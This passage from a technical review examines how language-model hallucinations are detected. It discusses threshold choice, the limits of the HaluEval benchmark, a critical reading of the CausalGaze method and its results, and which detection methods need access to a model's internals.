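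Raising the threshold makes the detector miss more ungrounded answers. Suppose the scores of both kinds of answer follow bell curves of equal width, far enough apart for 92.8% accuracy on balanced data. Moving the threshold to the 95% point would raise the share of correct flags from 40% to about 84%, but the detector would then catch only 67% of the ungrounded answers instead of 93%. Whether that's better depends on how harmful a missed ungrounded answer is compared with a false alarm. In practice, researchers should choose the threshold on a validation set with a realistic mix of answers.

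Published comparisons often don't have such a mix. *How Far Can You Get Without a GPU?* (2026) set its thresholds on 1,000 HaluEval items with nearly balanced classes. Its simplest detectors also treat more word overlap with the source as a sign of hallucination, because HaluEval's artificial false answers tend to share more words with the source than its faithful answers do. This works for HaluEval's question-answering and dialogue tasks, but it would be a strange rule for real documents.

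HaluEval is also an easy benchmark. In *Rethinking Evaluation for LLM Hallucination Detection* (2026), all five detectors had F1 scores above 0.8 on it, and one trained on labelled examples reached 0.996. On answers that models produced naturally from retrieved documents, every detector scored below 0.7. Some of the drop could come from a different proportion of bad answers, which also affects F1. A detector that flags every answer has an F1 of 0.67 when half of the answers are bad and 0.10 when 5% are.

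### CausalGaze and small interventions

Kong, Wu and colleagues developed *CausalGaze*, which appeared in the *Findings* of the ACL, a computational linguistics conference, in 2026. The method relies on false answers being more sensitive to small disturbances than factual ones, and it has five steps:

1. Run the language model on a question and its answer, and save the hidden states and attention weights from one layer.
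2. Treat these as a graph in which each token is a node and each attention weight $A_{ij}$ is an edge.
3. Estimate how much a small change to each edge would alter the detector's loss, the penalty for a wrong classification.
4. Let a small network rescale each edge according to its weight and this sensitivity.
5. Give the hidden states and the rescaled edges to a graph neural network, which classifies the answer as factual or false.

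The sensitivity in step 3 is

$$S = \left|A \odot \nabla_A \mathcal{L}_{\text{detector}}\right|$$

where $\odot$ multiplies matching entries and $\nabla_A$ is the gradient with respect to the attention weights.

Kong and colleagues call this a counterfactual intervention, but the sensitivity measures an edge's effect on the detector's verdict, not its causal effect on the language model's answer. Unlike activation patching, their method never reruns the language model with altered attention to see whether its answer changes. The loss also compares the verdict with the true label, which nobody has for a new answer, and the paper doesn't explain what takes its place.

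They tested the detector on Llama 2 7B, Qwen2 7B and Mistral 7B with four datasets: TruthfulQA (factually tricky questions), TriviaQA, SciQ (science questions) and the question-answering part of HaluEval. They selected 1,000 samples, apparently from each dataset, and used 400 for training, 200 for validation and 400 for testing. The models received no source text, so wrong answers are labeled false rather than unsupported. The table shows the AUROC averaged over the four datasets.

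| Method | What it uses | Llama 2 | Qwen2 | Mistral |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity | Answer probability | 0.585 | 0.555 | 0.557 |
| SelfCheckGPT | Agreement across samples | 0.652 | 0.620 | 0.611 |
| Semantic entropy | Agreement across samples | 0.679 | 0.643 | 0.656 |
| SAPLMA | Trained classifier on hidden states | 0.790 | 0.808 | 0.804 |
| HaluGNN | The same kind of graph, without the sensitivity step | 0.870 | 0.893 | 0.859 |
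| CausalGaze | Graph with rescaled edges | 0.877 | 0.908 | 0.885 |

HaluGNN already had most of the advantage over the low-compute baselines. CausalGaze adds between 0.007 and 0.026 AUROC on average. With 400 test answers, half of them false, an AUROC of 0.88 has a 95% interval of about ±0.034, so the true gains could easily be smaller or larger. The 3.3% improvement on TruthfulQA reported in the abstract fits only Qwen2, where the AUROC rose from 0.839 to 0.868. For Llama 2, it rose from 0.8803 to 0.8805.

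The low-compute baselines look suspiciously weak. Perplexity scored 0.502 on TriviaQA with Qwen2, no better than chance, while Roy and colleagues got 0.752 from confidence on the same dataset with Qwen2.5-7B. The models and samples differ, but that's a large gap for two similar measures. For Llama 2, three baselines have the same AUROC on SciQ and HaluEval to four decimal places, which looks like a copying error.

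The sensitivity step didn't help consistently either. Removing it lowered the F1 score from 0.800 to 0.632 for Llama 2 on HaluEval but raised it from 0.828 to 0.840 for Qwen2 on SciQ. Some of the large F1 differences may come from the threshold. On HaluEval with Llama 2, HaluGNN's AUROC was 0.914, close to CausalGaze's 0.928, yet its F1 was only 0.632, which suggests that it ranked the answers well but its threshold was poorly set.

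Kong and colleagues held out whole datasets, which many studies don't do. With Llama 2, CausalGaze's average F1 was 0.79 when it was trained and tested on the same dataset and 0.63 when the datasets differed. HaluGNN scored slightly lower on unfamiliar datasets, at 0.59. If half of the test answers were false, flagging every answer as false would have scored 0.67.

### How the two hypotheses can both hold

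An answer may be unsupported if it responds strongly to a small disturbance or weakly to the removal of the subject's name. In an invented example, the subject's name adds 7 to the log-odds of a recalled answer and 0.5 to those of a guess, while the small disturbance subtracts 0.5 from either.

| | Intact prompt | After a small disturbance | After removing the subject |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recalled answer | 99.3% | 98.9% | 11.9% |
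| Guess | 62.2% | 50.0% | 50.0% |

The disturbance lowers the probability of the recalled answer by 0.4 percentage points and that of the guess by 12.2. Removing the subject lowers the recalled answer's probability by 87.4 points and the guess's by 12.2 again. The recalled answer is therefore less sensitive than the guess to the disturbance but more sensitive to removing the subject. Part of this pattern comes from measuring effects in probabilities, since the disturbance shifts the log-odds of both answers equally.

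Neither test would help detect the associated hallucinations that Cheang and colleagues identified, since the false answer "Chicago" for Obama's birthplace could have the same numbers as the recalled answer in the table. Researchers should report results for these errors separately from those for other false answers.

There is little evidence for CausalGaze's assumption. In Akarlar's patching experiment, it was easier to make a correct run go wrong than to fix a false one, which is the opposite of what the assumption would suggest. This doesn't directly refute the assumption, because Akarlar replaced a whole hidden state instead of changing it slightly, and the corruption results lacked controls. A direct test would apply small changes to the attention weights, rerun the language model, and compare how much the log-odds of true and false answers change.

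### Which methods need access to the model

Activation patching needs more access to the model than any other method discussed here. The researcher has to read internal states and replace them during a run, which in practice means having the weights or the cooperation of someone who has them.

| Method | What it needs | Use on a closed model |
|---|---|---|
| Comparing the answer with a source | The answer and the source | Yes |
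| Agreement across samples | Several answers | Yes |
| Editing or removing a document | Control over the prompt | Yes |
| Answer probability | Token probabilities | Only if the provider returns them |
| Linear probe, CausalGaze | Hidden states, and attention weights for CausalGaze | Only by the provider |
| Causal tracing | Reading and replacing internal states | Only by the provider |

An outside auditor therefore can't trace an answer from a closed model such as GPT-5.5. Running the finished text through an open model would only measure causal effects in the open model. Yu, Li and colleagues also point out that a provider may show a model's full reasoning, a summary of it or none of it, and that displayed reasoning doesn't necessarily record the hidden computation.

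An auditor can still run some causal tests on a closed model by changing the input, as Abbas and colleagues did when they changed a number in the retrieved passages and asked again. This gives evidence about whether the document influenced the answer, but not about which path inside the model carried that influence.

Long texts can be a problem even for methods with access to the weights. Kong and colleagues acknowledge that their graph computation is too demanding for long texts. In *Rethinking Evaluation for LLM Hallucination Detection*, attention-based detection failed on 14% to 22% of the answers in one benchmark because the documents were too long.
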